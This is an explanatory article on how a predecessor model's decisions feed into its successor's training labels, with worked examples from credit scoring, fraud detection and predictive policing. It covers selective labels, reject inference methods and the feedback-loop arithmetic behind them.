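# How errors pass from one model to the next through training labels

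## How one model's decisions become the next model's training data

Most machine-learning models learn from past cases. Each case pairs recorded features, such as an applicant's income and debts, with a label, which is the answer attached to that case, such as "repaid", "clicked" or "toxic". Once an organisation starts using a model, the records that build up tend to become training data for its replacement. The first model is the predecessor, and its replacement is the successor. Because the predecessor helped to determine the labels, its errors can reach the successor through them. Each round of training a model, using it and collecting data for the next is a generation. Over several generations, an error may grow, level off or die out.

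For example, a lender might replace its credit-scoring model every January. The current model scores each applicant, and the lender approves anyone who scores 640 or higher. In March, the lender gives a loan to an applicant who scores 655 and refuses one who scores 625.

The borrower pays or falls behind, and in time the lender can label the account good or bad. That label is a real observation, but the earlier model may have affected it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the lender charges riskier-looking borrowers a higher interest rate, the rate itself makes default more likely.

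When a lender refuses an applicant, it has a record of his income, debts and score but can't know whether he would have repaid. The modellers can leave him out of the next training set, so that the new model learns only from people the previous one approved. Or they can estimate how he would have behaved and use that as his label, a common practice called reject inference. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual for credit-card examiners at the FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes a normal development sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad accounts and about 750 rejected applicants, whom the modellers classify as good or bad by assumption. The FDIC considers it too expensive to lend to such applicants just to improve the model.

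Unlabeled cases can outnumber labeled ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans with a known outcome and 337,277 rejected applications in the 2012 records of the US online lender LendingClub, so about 86% of the cases have no repayment label. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Only 169 of the 4,000 defaulted, which leaves few bad accounts to learn from.

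Replacing the model every January is a simplification. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), drawn up with large US banks, notes that lenders refit machine-learning models for underwriting more slowly than those for marketing or fraud. Lenders also have to wait for labels. FICO scores, the most familiar American credit scores, rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over the following 24 months. A lender that waited that long for every label would be training on loans that an even earlier model had approved.

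### Six routes into the labels

Refusing is one of the ways a model can shape what its successor learns. These ways fall into six groups, and several can occur in the same system at once.

- The predecessor's decisions settle which outcomes anyone sees. Repayment is visible only for approved loans, and job performance only for people the firm hired; statisticians call such data selective labels. Policing has a version of the problem too. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes crime-prediction software that sends more officers to certain neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, which then justify sending more officers.
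- Its guesses fill the gaps. A label that a model assigns in place of an observed outcome or a human judgement is a pseudo-label, and an estimated repayment for a refused applicant can be one.
- Its predictions change the outcomes. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, warn that clinicians who act on an imperfect model alter the very outcomes that later data will record. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, find that replacing a risk score that already drives interventions leads to miscalibration, a mismatch between the stated risks and the real frequencies.
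- It chooses what people see. Nobody can click on a film that the recommender never showed, so a missing click may mean dislike or may mean only that the film was not on the screen.
- It sways the people who label. A moderator who sees a suggested verdict of "toxic" before reading a comment may agree with it more readily than she would have done unprompted.
- It writes or filters the data itself. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of users who let a model tag their photographs and post the results online, where the developer later collects them as training data. Models also score and select data, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in such scoring models to the language models underneath them. Repeated training on model-written data can end in model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

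### Random and systematic error

The damage depends heavily on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors have no consistent direction. If a clerk mistakenly overstates some applicants' incomes and understates others by similar amounts, the average will be about right, and it gets more accurate as the number of applicants grows. Systematic errors shift the average in one direction, and adding more applicants doesn't correct the shift.

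More data can make an analyst more confident in a wrong estimate when an earlier model's decisions have changed the outcomes. Suppose that people in a certain trade would default 10% of the time at the ordinary interest rate. An earlier model rates them as risky, so the lender charges them more, and 14% default. An analyst with 100 of these loans would typically estimate a default rate of 14%, give or take 7 points, and could not rule out the true figure of 10%. With 10,000 loans, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 points, so the analyst becomes confident in an estimate that is still wrong for the ordinary rate.

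*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves a similar result for generative models. If the real data added in each round come from one fixed, biased distribution, repeated training converges on that distribution instead of the true one, at the same rate as it would converge on the true one with unbiased data.

A model can also turn uncertainty into systematic error. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of healthcare workers that don't show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset where nurses are twice as common. A classifier that always picks the likelier label will label every new photograph "nurse". That is the best guess for each photograph, and it is right two-thirds of the time, but adding these labels to the training data pushes the share of nurses well above two-thirds. A classifier that assigned the labels at random, with two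 "nurse" labels for every "doctor", would make more mistakes, since it would be right only five times in nine, but it would preserve the overall balance.

Random error can also cause harm. It averages out when new observations keep coming in from the world, but when each generation trains on a finite sample of its predecessor's output, sampling errors pass from one generation to the next. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) models this with Wright–Fisher drift, a standard tool of population genetics in which every generation is a random draw from the one before, and adds a measurable bias. Rare items are most at risk. An item missing from a sample has a frequency of zero in the next generation, and only outside data can bring it back.

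### A simple model of inheritance

The arithmetic of inherited systematic error fits on one line:

b(t+1) = e + g·b(t)

Here b(t) is the bias of the model in generation t, such as the number of percentage points by which it overstates a group's default risk. The term e is the error each generation adds to what it inherits. The carry-over factor g is the share of a model's bias that reappears in its successor. If the bias settles at a constant value b, then b = e + g·b, which gives b = e/(1 − g).

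Take e = 2 percentage points and start from a model with no bias.

| Carry-over factor g | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 | settles at 20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | adds 2 every generation |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 114.5 | grows without limit |

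These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an actual lender. After five generations, the bias is 8 points with a factor of 0.9, 10 with a factor of 1 and 12 with a factor of 1.1. These are close enough that a lender with five years of annual models would struggle to tell whether its bias would level off or keep growing. The factor also determines how long a single mistake lasts. With no new error, a bias of 10 points falls to 5 in one generation when g is 0.5, but takes between six and seven generations when g is 0.9.

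In the photo-tagging case, the carry-over factor g is the model-tagged share of new data. Suppose that in each round people tag m new photographs and the model tags k, so g = k/(m + k). Suppose too that training never makes a model's bias exceed that of its training data by more than δ. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total amplification then stays below δ·(m + k)/m, however many rounds follow. This bound equals e/(1 − g), with δ as the new error e. If δ is 2 points, the bound is 4 points when people and the model tag equal numbers of photographs, and 20 points when the model tags nine for every one that people tag.

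*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives the same sort of recurrence for predictions that influence what they predict. Each new model equals a stable part, which reflects the world, plus a factor times the current model. Repeated retraining converges when the factor is between 0 and 1, but there is no stable point when it is exactly 1. Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy. With a factor of 0.5, the predictions settle at twice the stable part, because the model's influence has become a lasting part of the outcomes it trains on.

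The one-line model simplifies by using a single factor for everybody, whereas Hardt lets the factor differ from case to case and from round to round. An average below 1 can then hide a group of applicants for whom the factor is above 1. The model also assumes that each generation trains only on the latest data, but many developers add new data to the old, so errors enter and leave more slowly. The factor can be negative, so that an error in one direction produces an error in the other, as when drivers follow a traffic forecast to a quiet road and jam it. With g = −0.5 and e = 2, the bias swings back and forth and settles near 1.3 points.

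In practice, the error also cannot grow forever, because a default rate cannot be wrong by 114 points. Pagan and colleagues note that this kind of saturation can stabilise a loop that amplifies its own input, though possibly at a level nobody would want. Developers also have some control over the factor. Hardt shows that penalising large predictions during training shrinks it, and that a strong enough penalty makes even a runaway loop settle. However, the predictions then come out at the wrong scale. In the version with one factor for all cases, they still rank those cases correctly, which may be enough for a recommender but is less useful to a lender that needs actual default rates.

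### Five feedback loops, and the one that alters labels

The recurrence does not distinguish between the routes by which decisions become training data. Pagan and colleagues identify five feedback loops, classified by the part of the system that a decision changes. They checked this classification against 24 papers on automated decision-making.

A model's decisions can affect later training data through five kinds of feedback loop, all of which can occur at once in lending. In a sampling loop, decisions affect who uses the system next, as when people stop using a voice assistant that handles their accents badly. In an individual loop, decisions change the person, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions. In a feature loop, they change only what the records show about the person, as when a repaid loan raises a credit score. In an ML model loop, decisions determine which pairs of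 features and labels join the training data, so a refused applicant has no repayment label. In an outcome loop, the decision changes the outcome before anyone records it, as when a higher interest rate affects whether a borrower repays.

Only the outcome loop acts directly on the label, and it closes only if the altered outcome goes back into training or validation data. The ML model loop skews which cases are selected but leaves their recorded labels unchanged. An individual loop can lead to different labels later, but those labels correctly describe a person who has changed. Because the scheme starts from decisions about people, it has no separate category for cases where a model's answer replaces an observation or influences a human judgement, as happens with pseudo-labels, machine-written text and swayed labellers.

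Pagan and colleagues also simulated each loop on a platform that recommends a single item to two groups of users. In the outcome loop simulation, one group was more interested in the item than the other. They assumed that recommending the item raises the chance of a click by 20% and that withholding it lowers the chance by as much. The model started out unbiased. After about 10,000 steps, its estimates of interest, on a scale from 0 to 1, settled about 0.2 too high for the more interested group and 0.2 too low for the other, because it had learned to predict clicks that its own recommendations had influenced.

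In the ML model loop, by contrast, the error for the keen group soon vanished, but the error for the less keen group lasted much longer because the platform seldom showed those users the item and so had little data on their responses. In the feature loop, the two groups were equally keen on average. The records of past clicks at first understated one group's interest, but new clicks gradually corrected this bias.

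## Outcomes seen only where the earlier model allowed them

With selective labels, a lender's records show repayment only for the applicants its model accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) treats this as a repeating cycle in which the lender scores applicants, accepts those who reach the cutoff, sees whether they repay, and trains the next model on those cases. The next model's scores then determine which applicants get labels in the following round.

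Courts face the same problem with bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out that a court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases him. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing labels that exist but haven't been observed from those that never come into being. An untested patient still either has the disease or doesn't, but a refused loan applicant has no repayment outcome to record because he never had a loan.

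Outcomes can be missing for an entire range of applicants. LendingClub required a FICO score of at least 660 in 2012, and *Hidden Tails* counts 180,903 applications below that line, 46% of the total, none of which led to a loan. A later model trained on these records can assess an applicant with a FICO score of 620 only by extending a pattern it found among people with scores of 660 or higher.

### When missing labels mislead the next model

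Whether the gaps do harm depends on why the labels are missing. Write X for an applicant's recorded features, y for the repayment outcome, and a = 1 if the lender observed that outcome. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) gives the standard definitions for credit:

- Labels are missing at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a | X). Once the recorded features are known, the outcome tells you nothing more about who got a loan.
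- Labels are missing not at random if P(a | X, y) still depends on y, because something outside the recorded features influenced both the decision and the repayment.

The names are confusing, since a strict cutoff involves no chance at all. But if the score uses only recorded features, and the score alone decides, the labels are missing at random in this technical sense. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | X, a = 1) = P(a = 1 | X, y) · P(y | X) / P(a = 1 | X) = P(y | X).

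When labels are missing at random, applicants who got loans repay at the same rate as all applicants with identical records would have. Their repayments are therefore fair evidence for a model that estimates this rate, although there is little of it for weaker applicants. For this reason, *Fighting Sampling Bias* notes that a method such as logistic regression needs no correction in this case.

But the formula divides by P(a = 1 | X), which is zero for LendingClub applicants below 660. The model has to extrapolate to these applicants, which works only if it is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true repayment rates for every value of X.

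Valdrighi and colleagues prove that one round of retraining can move a misspecified model as far from the full-data answer as its parameters allow. Their example, translated into lending, has two types of applicant, coded x = −1 and x = +1, and all of them repay. Nine in ten are type −1. The model puts the probability of repayment at σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function and θ can be anything from 0 to some maximum B, so it can rate type +1 above type −1 but can't rate both highly. With labels for everyone, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives each type a 50% chance of repaying. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0 and accepts applicants whose score θx is at least 0, it lends only to type +1, sees them all repay, and raises θ to B when it retrains. This happens even though the predictions changed nobody's behaviour and the labels were missing at random.

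When labels are missing not at random, even a correctly specified model makes biased predictions. Manual overrides are a common cause. *Fighting Sampling Bias* mentions British applicants with a County Court Judgment, which is a court order over an unpaid debt. A lender may reject these applicants by hand even though the scorecard approves them. If the training data don't record the judgment, the accepted applicants look the same in the data as the rejected ones but repay more reliably. Overrides in an applicant's favour have a similar effect. If a loan officer approves a few low scorers she has reason to trust, low scorers in general look safer than they are.

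Losing a feature causes the same bias without any human discretion. Suppose the predecessor used records of missed payments that the lender can no longer access. Among applicants with a certain income and job, half have missed a payment and would repay 50% of the time, while the other half would repay 90% of the time. The predecessor accepted only those with no missed payments. The successor, which has only income and job as features, learns a repayment rate of 90% from the records, but the true rate for the whole group is 70%. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) therefore lists access to the features behind the current scoring model as a requirement for correcting the bias.

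It isn't always clear which case applies. By the definition above, labels can be missing at random even when a bank declines the applicants it thinks most likely to default. *The price of a weak shadow variable* treats the gaps in its German bank's data as missing not at random "by construction" because the bank did this. But the bank scored people on 13 characteristics, and if the score alone determined whom it declined, the labels are missing at random for any model that includes all 13.

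The lender also cannot settle the matter by testing, because it lacks the labels it would need. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that without these labels, methods for guessing the missing outcomes rest entirely on expert judgement. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious approach, which gives each refused applicant a range of plausible repayment rates and trains the model against the worst case in that range. They prove that the resulting error in one round of retraining is at most proportional to the average width of the ranges, where the width for accepted applicants is zero.

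### Why pessimistic errors last longer

Selective labels treat the two directions of error very differently. Suppose a lender earns $100 when a borrower repays and loses $300 when one defaults. It breaks even at a repayment rate of 75%, since 0.75 × 100 = 0.25 × 300. The predecessor misjudges two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 80% | 60% |
| Predecessor's estimate | 70% | 80% |
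| Lender's decision | refuses | accepts |
| New labels | none | one for each loan |
| Successor's estimate | still 70% | falls towards 60% |

The error about group B corrects itself quickly. If the estimate of 80% came from 50 old loans, 40 of which went well, then after n new loans it will be about (40 + 0.6n)/(50 + n). This drops below 75% by the 17th loan. The lender loses an average of $60 per new loan, or about $1,000 in all, before it stops lending to the group.

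Group A would have earned the lender $20 per loan. Refusing 1,000 such applicants a year costs the lender $20,000 and denies most of them a loan they would have repaid, and no default reveals the mistake. Group A's 10-point error passes to the successor in full, so its carry-over factor is 1. After 100 new loans, group B's factor is 50/150, or one third, and its error has shrunk from 20 points to under 7.

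Chance alone can produce an error like the one about group A. A lender with no initial opinion might lend to 20 members of the group and shut it out if fewer than 15 repay. If the true repayment rate is 80%, that happens about one time in five, and the lender then gets no more data that could reveal the mistake. A lucky start for group B only delays the correction, because the lender keeps lending to the group and seeing who repays. The withdrawn feature described earlier also causes an optimistic error, which tends to fade once the lender has lost money on enough bad loans.

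The calculation assumes that each group has its own estimate. Many models share information between groups, so new loans to people similar to those in group A can move group A's estimate up or down, depending on how similar they really are.

### What the lender's own scores show

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated many rounds of this kind of retraining. They began with a full dataset U, in which every outcome is known, and let a simulated bank build up its customers as follows:

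C(0) = n₀ people drawn at random from U

C(t) = C(t−1) plus everyone whom model M(t−1) accepts from a new random sample of n′ people

Each model M(t) trains on the customers C(t). The new sample comes from everyone in U who isn't yet a customer, so someone the bank refused can be sampled again later. For comparison, an "oracle" model trains on every person sampled, including those the bank would have refused.

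The data covered 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, 31,389 loans from the Chinese platform PPDai and 121,974 LendingClub loans from 2017. Scarone and Baeza-Yates used random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. They started each run with 6,000 to 60,000 customers, enough for accuracy to have levelled off.

The oracle's scores barely moved. The bank's accuracy fell on every dataset with both methods, except on LendingClub at the cutoff that maximised accuracy. Its precision, the share of accepted people who deserved acceptance, held steady or rose slightly. Its recall, the share of deserving people whom the model accepted, rose markedly in every case. Scarone and Baeza-Yates argue that a manager watching these figures would conclude that the system was improving and could blame the lower accuracy on a changing market.

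Recall rises largely because later rounds add only people whom the model accepted, so the good borrowers it rejects in those rounds are not counted. Suppose the first pool contains 1,000 good borrowers and the model recognises 700 of them, for a recall of 70%. After later rounds add another 1,000 good borrowers, all accepted by the model, recall is 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85%, although the model may be no better at recognising good borrowers.

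The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because the paper defines a prediction of 1 as repayment, but its scores for the Taiwanese data fit only the opposite coding. About 78% of those customers repaid, and the random forest had a recall of 0.35. If that were the recall for repayers, the model would have missed 65% of them and its accuracy could not have exceeded 49%, yet the reported accuracy is 81%. If the simulation also coded default as 1, the bank was admitting the people it expected to default. Admitting expected repayers would probably have raised the measured accuracy, because the same scores imply that about 83% of them do repay. So the study is better evidence that a filtered pool distorts a lender's scores than evidence of how much the model itself deteriorates.

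Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, measured a similar illusion in fraud detection, using more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. Banks never learn whether a blocked application was honest, and they commonly label it "fraud" when training the next model. The researchers simulated this over four monthly rounds, each time setting the cutoff so that the model appeared to flag 5% of honest applicants. Because the blocking was only simulated, they could check that figure against the true labels. Among older applicants, the real share of honest people flagged rose from 8% to 30%. The bank's own check could not detect the problem because both the training and the validation data labeled every honest person blocked by the earlier model as a fraudster.

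### When the model decides where to look

Inspectors find violations only in the places they visit, so a model that directs inspections also determines which violations enter the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyse this with an urn model from probability theory in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

Suppose a police department has one officer to patrol two neighbourhoods, A and B. The department keeps an urn with a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each morning it draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If he discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

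Suppose first that crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, so that a visit to either one turns up an incident with probability λ. The urn changes only on days with a discovery, and on those days it behaves as a standard Pólya urn. Its share of red balls settles at a random value, drawn from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so 95 to 5 is as likely as 50 to 50. If the starting counts are large, the final split stays close to the one in the old records. The two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. With these counts and equal crime rates, the first area's share would settle within about 3 points of 62%, and further patrols would not bring it to 50%.

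Now let the chance of a discovery be λ_A in one neighbourhood and λ_B in the other. If x is the current share of red balls, the expected share of red among newly added balls exceeds x by

x(1 − x)(λ_A − λ_B) / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B).

This is positive whenever A has more crime, whatever the value of x, so the share of red drifts up to 1. Ensign and colleagues give an example where the crime rates are 10% and 11%. Patrols in proportion to crime would be split roughly 48 to 52, but in the urn model they all end up in the neighbourhood with 11%.

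With rates so close together, an urn that starts with equal counts typically reaches a 90–10 split only after the busier neighbourhood's count has grown about 30-billion-fold. The split grows faster when the rates are further apart or older records are dropped sooner. To imitate software that trains on recent records, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day, and used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for the two Oakland areas. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area, which should have received 57% of them.

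Incidents that residents report limit the drift, because they enter the records wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula that puts the busier area's share at about 60%, only 3 points too high, if reports and discoveries carry equal weight. But they doubt the assumption behind this result, that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

The proposed fix records a smaller share of the incidents discovered in heavily patrolled areas. After the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and records the incident only if the colours differ. The chance of adding a red ball is then x · λ_A · (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x) · λ_B · x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, as they should. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the department discards 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10%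 of those in B.

Ensign and colleagues tested this filter on the published algorithm of PredPol, then a leading vendor of crime-forecasting software, without altering the algorithm. Without the filter, its forecasts varied widely across 300 simulated one-year runs. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

Weighting works only if every neighbourhood gets some visits. A lender with a strict cutoff has no loans below it, so there are no records there to weight. This is one argument for accepting a few applicants at random.

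### The Oakland simulation and the field trials

Ensign and colleagues took their Oakland data from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which applied PredPol's algorithm to the city's police records of drug crime. In those records, neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. But estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city.

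Lum and Isaac had the algorithm choose places to patrol for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This result involves no feedback, because the algorithm only reproduced the pattern in its input. To add feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra incidents into the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between targeted places and others then widened over the year.

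The Markup (2021), a news organisation, pointed out that the study didn't examine forecasts that PredPol had actually issued. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home and that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the widening gap doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. That is right, but the gap does depend on the assumed 20%, which nobody had measured.

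Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler replied directly in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, using a randomised trial that ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, drawn up by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The map was chosen at random, and officers did not know which they had. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice as high on algorithm days, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. Brantingham and Mohler disclosed that they were co-founders of PredPol.

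The trial addressed a narrower question than the simulation did. It compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have shared any bias in the department's records. The forecasts also covered burglary and car crime, which victims mostly report themselves, so the feedback loop from crimes discovered by police was weak from the start. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trial didn't track where patrols would concentrate after long use. Los Angeles dropped the software in 2020, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

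Patrols can also prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) ran a year-long experiment in Pittsburgh in which forecasts switched weekly between the two halves of each police zone. Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in the forecast hot spots that received extra patrols than in those that didn't, and they found no sign of excessive arrests. They stress that this depended on officers engaging with residents instead of cracking down on minor offences. Where patrols deter crime and rarely add arrests, more visits can lead to fewer recorded incidents, whereas in the urn model they lead to more.

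Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. Both concentrated patrols over time, so the loop doesn't require a sophisticated model. PredPol's method was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings and usually the fairest between Black and white neighbourhoods. But its bias tended to grow faster, and a longer run might have reversed the ranking. In some settings the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

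## Filling the gaps for refused applicants with estimates

A lender that wants its next model to cover refused applicants has to estimate how they would have repaid, unless it is willing to lend to them to find out. Most methods of doing this, called reject inference, start with scores from an earlier model. Alibaba Cloud's *refuse to infer*, a manual page for one commercial tool, gives typical instructions. The user scores accepted and refused applicants with an earlier scorecard and feeds both files into the tool, which returns a label for every refused applicant. The user then trains the next scorecard on those labels along with the real ones.

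### What the methods do with a refused applicant

Suppose 400 applicants got roughly the same score. Loan officers had some discretion, so the lender accepted 100 and refused 300. Of the 100 borrowers, 10 defaulted. The simpler methods produce very different training data from these records.

| Method | Treatment of the 300 refused applicants | Default rate in the new training data |
|---|---|---|
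| Leave them out | none | 10% |
| Label all refusals bad | 300 bad labels | 77.5% |
| Hard cutoff at 15% risk | estimated risk is 10%, so 300 good labels | 2.5% |
| Hard cutoff at 8% risk | estimated risk is 10%, so 300 bad labels | 77.5% |
| Fuzzy augmentation | each counts as 0.9 of a good case and 0.1 of a bad one | 10% |
| Parcelling, with risk assumed 1.5 times as high | 45 bad and 255 good labels, at random | 13.8% |
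| Reweighting | none, but each accepted borrower counts four times | 10% |

If 20% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the true default rate for all 400 applicants is 17.5%. None of these methods produces that figure, and the lender can't tell which comes closest.

Labelling every refused applicant as bad treats the predecessor's decision as if it were the outcome. Suppose 80% of a group would repay, but the predecessor estimates 70% and therefore refuses them all. The new training data then record a repayment rate of zero for the group. The error has grown from 10 percentage points to 80, a carry-over factor of 8, and the successor learns to imitate the refusals.

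A hard cutoff labels each refused applicant as good or bad by comparing their score with a threshold. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, advises users to choose a threshold that makes the refused group riskier than the accepted one. The resulting labels ignore the uncertainty in the scores. With a threshold of 15%, someone with an estimated 14% risk of default is treated as certain to repay and someone with a 16% risk as certain to default, so small errors in the scores can produce completely wrong labels. Fuzzy augmentation, the default in Alibaba Cloud's tool, avoids this by entering each refused applicant twice, once as good and once as bad, weighted by the estimated probabilities.

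In parcelling, the modeller sorts refused applicants into score bands and assigns labels at random within each band, at a chosen default rate. The modeller usually starts with the rate among accepted borrowers in the same band, then raises it, assuming that the lender had reasons to consider the refused applicants riskier. This can work even when labels are missing not at random, provided that the increase is right. But the modeller can't use the accepted loans to check the increase, and the earlier model still determines each applicant's band.

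*An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques*, a presentation by Gregory and Etimova (2013) for the credit bureau Experian, describes a related method called reclassification. The modeller uses a scorecard to pick out the worst of the refused applicants and labels them bad. Gregory and Etimova warn that this method repeats earlier decisions, so the old and new scorecards disagree about few applicants (a small "swap set").

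Reweighting invents no labels. The modeller gives each accepted borrower the weight

w(X) = 1 / P(a = 1 | X),

where P(a = 1 | X) is the chance that the lender would accept someone with features X. In the example that chance is one in four, so each borrower stands for four applicants. The method assumes that accepted and refused applicants with the same features would have performed alike. An error in reconstructing the predecessor's acceptance policy becomes an error in the weights. Below a strict cutoff there is again nothing to weight.

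James Heckman's two-step model, which he published in 1979, is meant for labels missing not at random. The modeller first uses all the applications to estimate how likely each person was to get a loan. The second step models repayment among the accepted borrowers, with an extra term for how surprising each acceptance was. In the linear version,

E(y | X, a = 1) = Xβ + c · λ(Zγ), where λ(v) = φ(v)/Φ(v).

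Here Z contains the features used in the decision, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. λ is large for people who were unlikely to be accepted. The coefficient c measures how much the unrecorded reasons for accepting someone also affect repayment. If loan officers approve low scorers only when their bank statements look reassuring, including λ can separate the effect of the officers' judgement from that of the low score.

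Heckman's model assumes normally distributed errors. In practice it also needs a feature that affected acceptance but not repayment. Without one, λ is just a curved function of the features already in X, and the correction depends entirely on the shape of that curve. The model's first step is fitted to the predecessor's decisions. If the predecessor applied a strict cutoff to recorded features, those features fully explain every acceptance and leave no unexplained variation for the correction to use. Banasik and Crook, in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, combined Heckman's approach with reweighting.

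Credit-bureau data can supply actual outcomes, which the other methods lack. If a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere, the lender can look up how that loan went and use the result as a label. This assumes that the other loan was similar in size, price and timing. Applicants whom every lender refused have no such record, so if lenders rely on similar scores, they all lack outcomes for the same people. A cheaper variant assigns labels from the applicant's bureau score, so the labels come from someone else's model instead of the lender's old one.

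In self-learning, the modeller trains a model on accepted loans, uses it to score the refused applicants, labels those with the most confident predictions, adds them to the training data and retrains. The modeller then repeats the process with the remaining applicants. A wrong label from the first round becomes training data for the model that assigns labels in the second, so errors can compound before the successor model makes any lending decisions.

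### Why accepted loans cannot settle the matter

Hand and Henley raised the basic doubt about these estimates in their 1993 paper *Can reject inference ever work?* The lender's records would be the same whether the 300 refused applicants in the example would have defaulted 10% or 50% of the time, so no calculation on those records can distinguish the two cases. Differences between the methods' estimates come from their assumptions.

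Tom (2023), in *Reject Inference Fallacies*, makes the point bluntly: inferring how refused applicants would perform from a model built on approved ones provides no new information. With fuzzy augmentation and logistic regression, this is easy to prove. Training on the accepted loans yields coefficients θ̂ that satisfy

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ(θ̂)) xᵢ = 0, summed over accepted loans,

where yᵢ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the predicted probability of default and xᵢ holds the borrower's features. The refused applicants, with the model's own predictions as their labels, add the term

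Σ (pⱼ(θ̂) − pⱼ(θ)) xⱼ, summed over refused applicants.

This is zero when θ = θ̂, so the old coefficients still solve the enlarged problem. As long as the modeller keeps the same features and adds no penalty on the coefficients, retraining returns the same model, and its errors about refused applicants carry over with a factor of exactly 1. The estimates only look more certain, because with four times as many cases standard software would report margins of error about half as wide.

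Practitioners respond that past decisions may contain information that the repayment records lack, since a loan officer may have turned someone down for a good reason that nobody recorded. FICO's *New technique for reject inference enables better, easier reconstruction* describes a method that uses the historical pattern of "reasonable accept and reject decisions" along with repayment data. But FICO also notes that scores and fixed rules guide the vast majority of these decisions. If decisions were based on a score, the pattern of refusals mostly repeats information already in the score, and treating it as new evidence counts the earlier model's output twice.

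A better defence is that leaving out refused applicants also involves an assumption. The finished model will score everyone who applies, including people like those the lender used to refuse, so it extrapolates whether or not the modeller considers this. Tom finds that a model trained only on approved applicants already extrapolates quite well, and proposes a test of whether a lender needs a broader approved group. *Reject Inference* (2025), a credit-scoring conference paper, describes a split between researchers who attribute any benefit from the estimates to pure chance and those who see moderate gains.

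Statisticians have looked for a way out through what they call a shadow variable. It must predict repayment, but once repayment and the other features are known, it must reveal nothing more about who got a loan. Michael Bücker's *The price of a weak shadow variable*, which reanalyses the German bank data on 9,780 applications, shows what such a variable would contribute. The model for whether the lender sees an outcome is

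P(a = 1 | y, X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γ₀ + γ_X·X + γ_Y·y))).

If γ_Y is zero, labels are missing at random. Without a shadow variable, the equations have one solution for each possible value of γ_Y. These solutions all fit the observed data but can imply different default rates among refused applicants. A shadow variable adds the one equation needed to determine which solution is correct.

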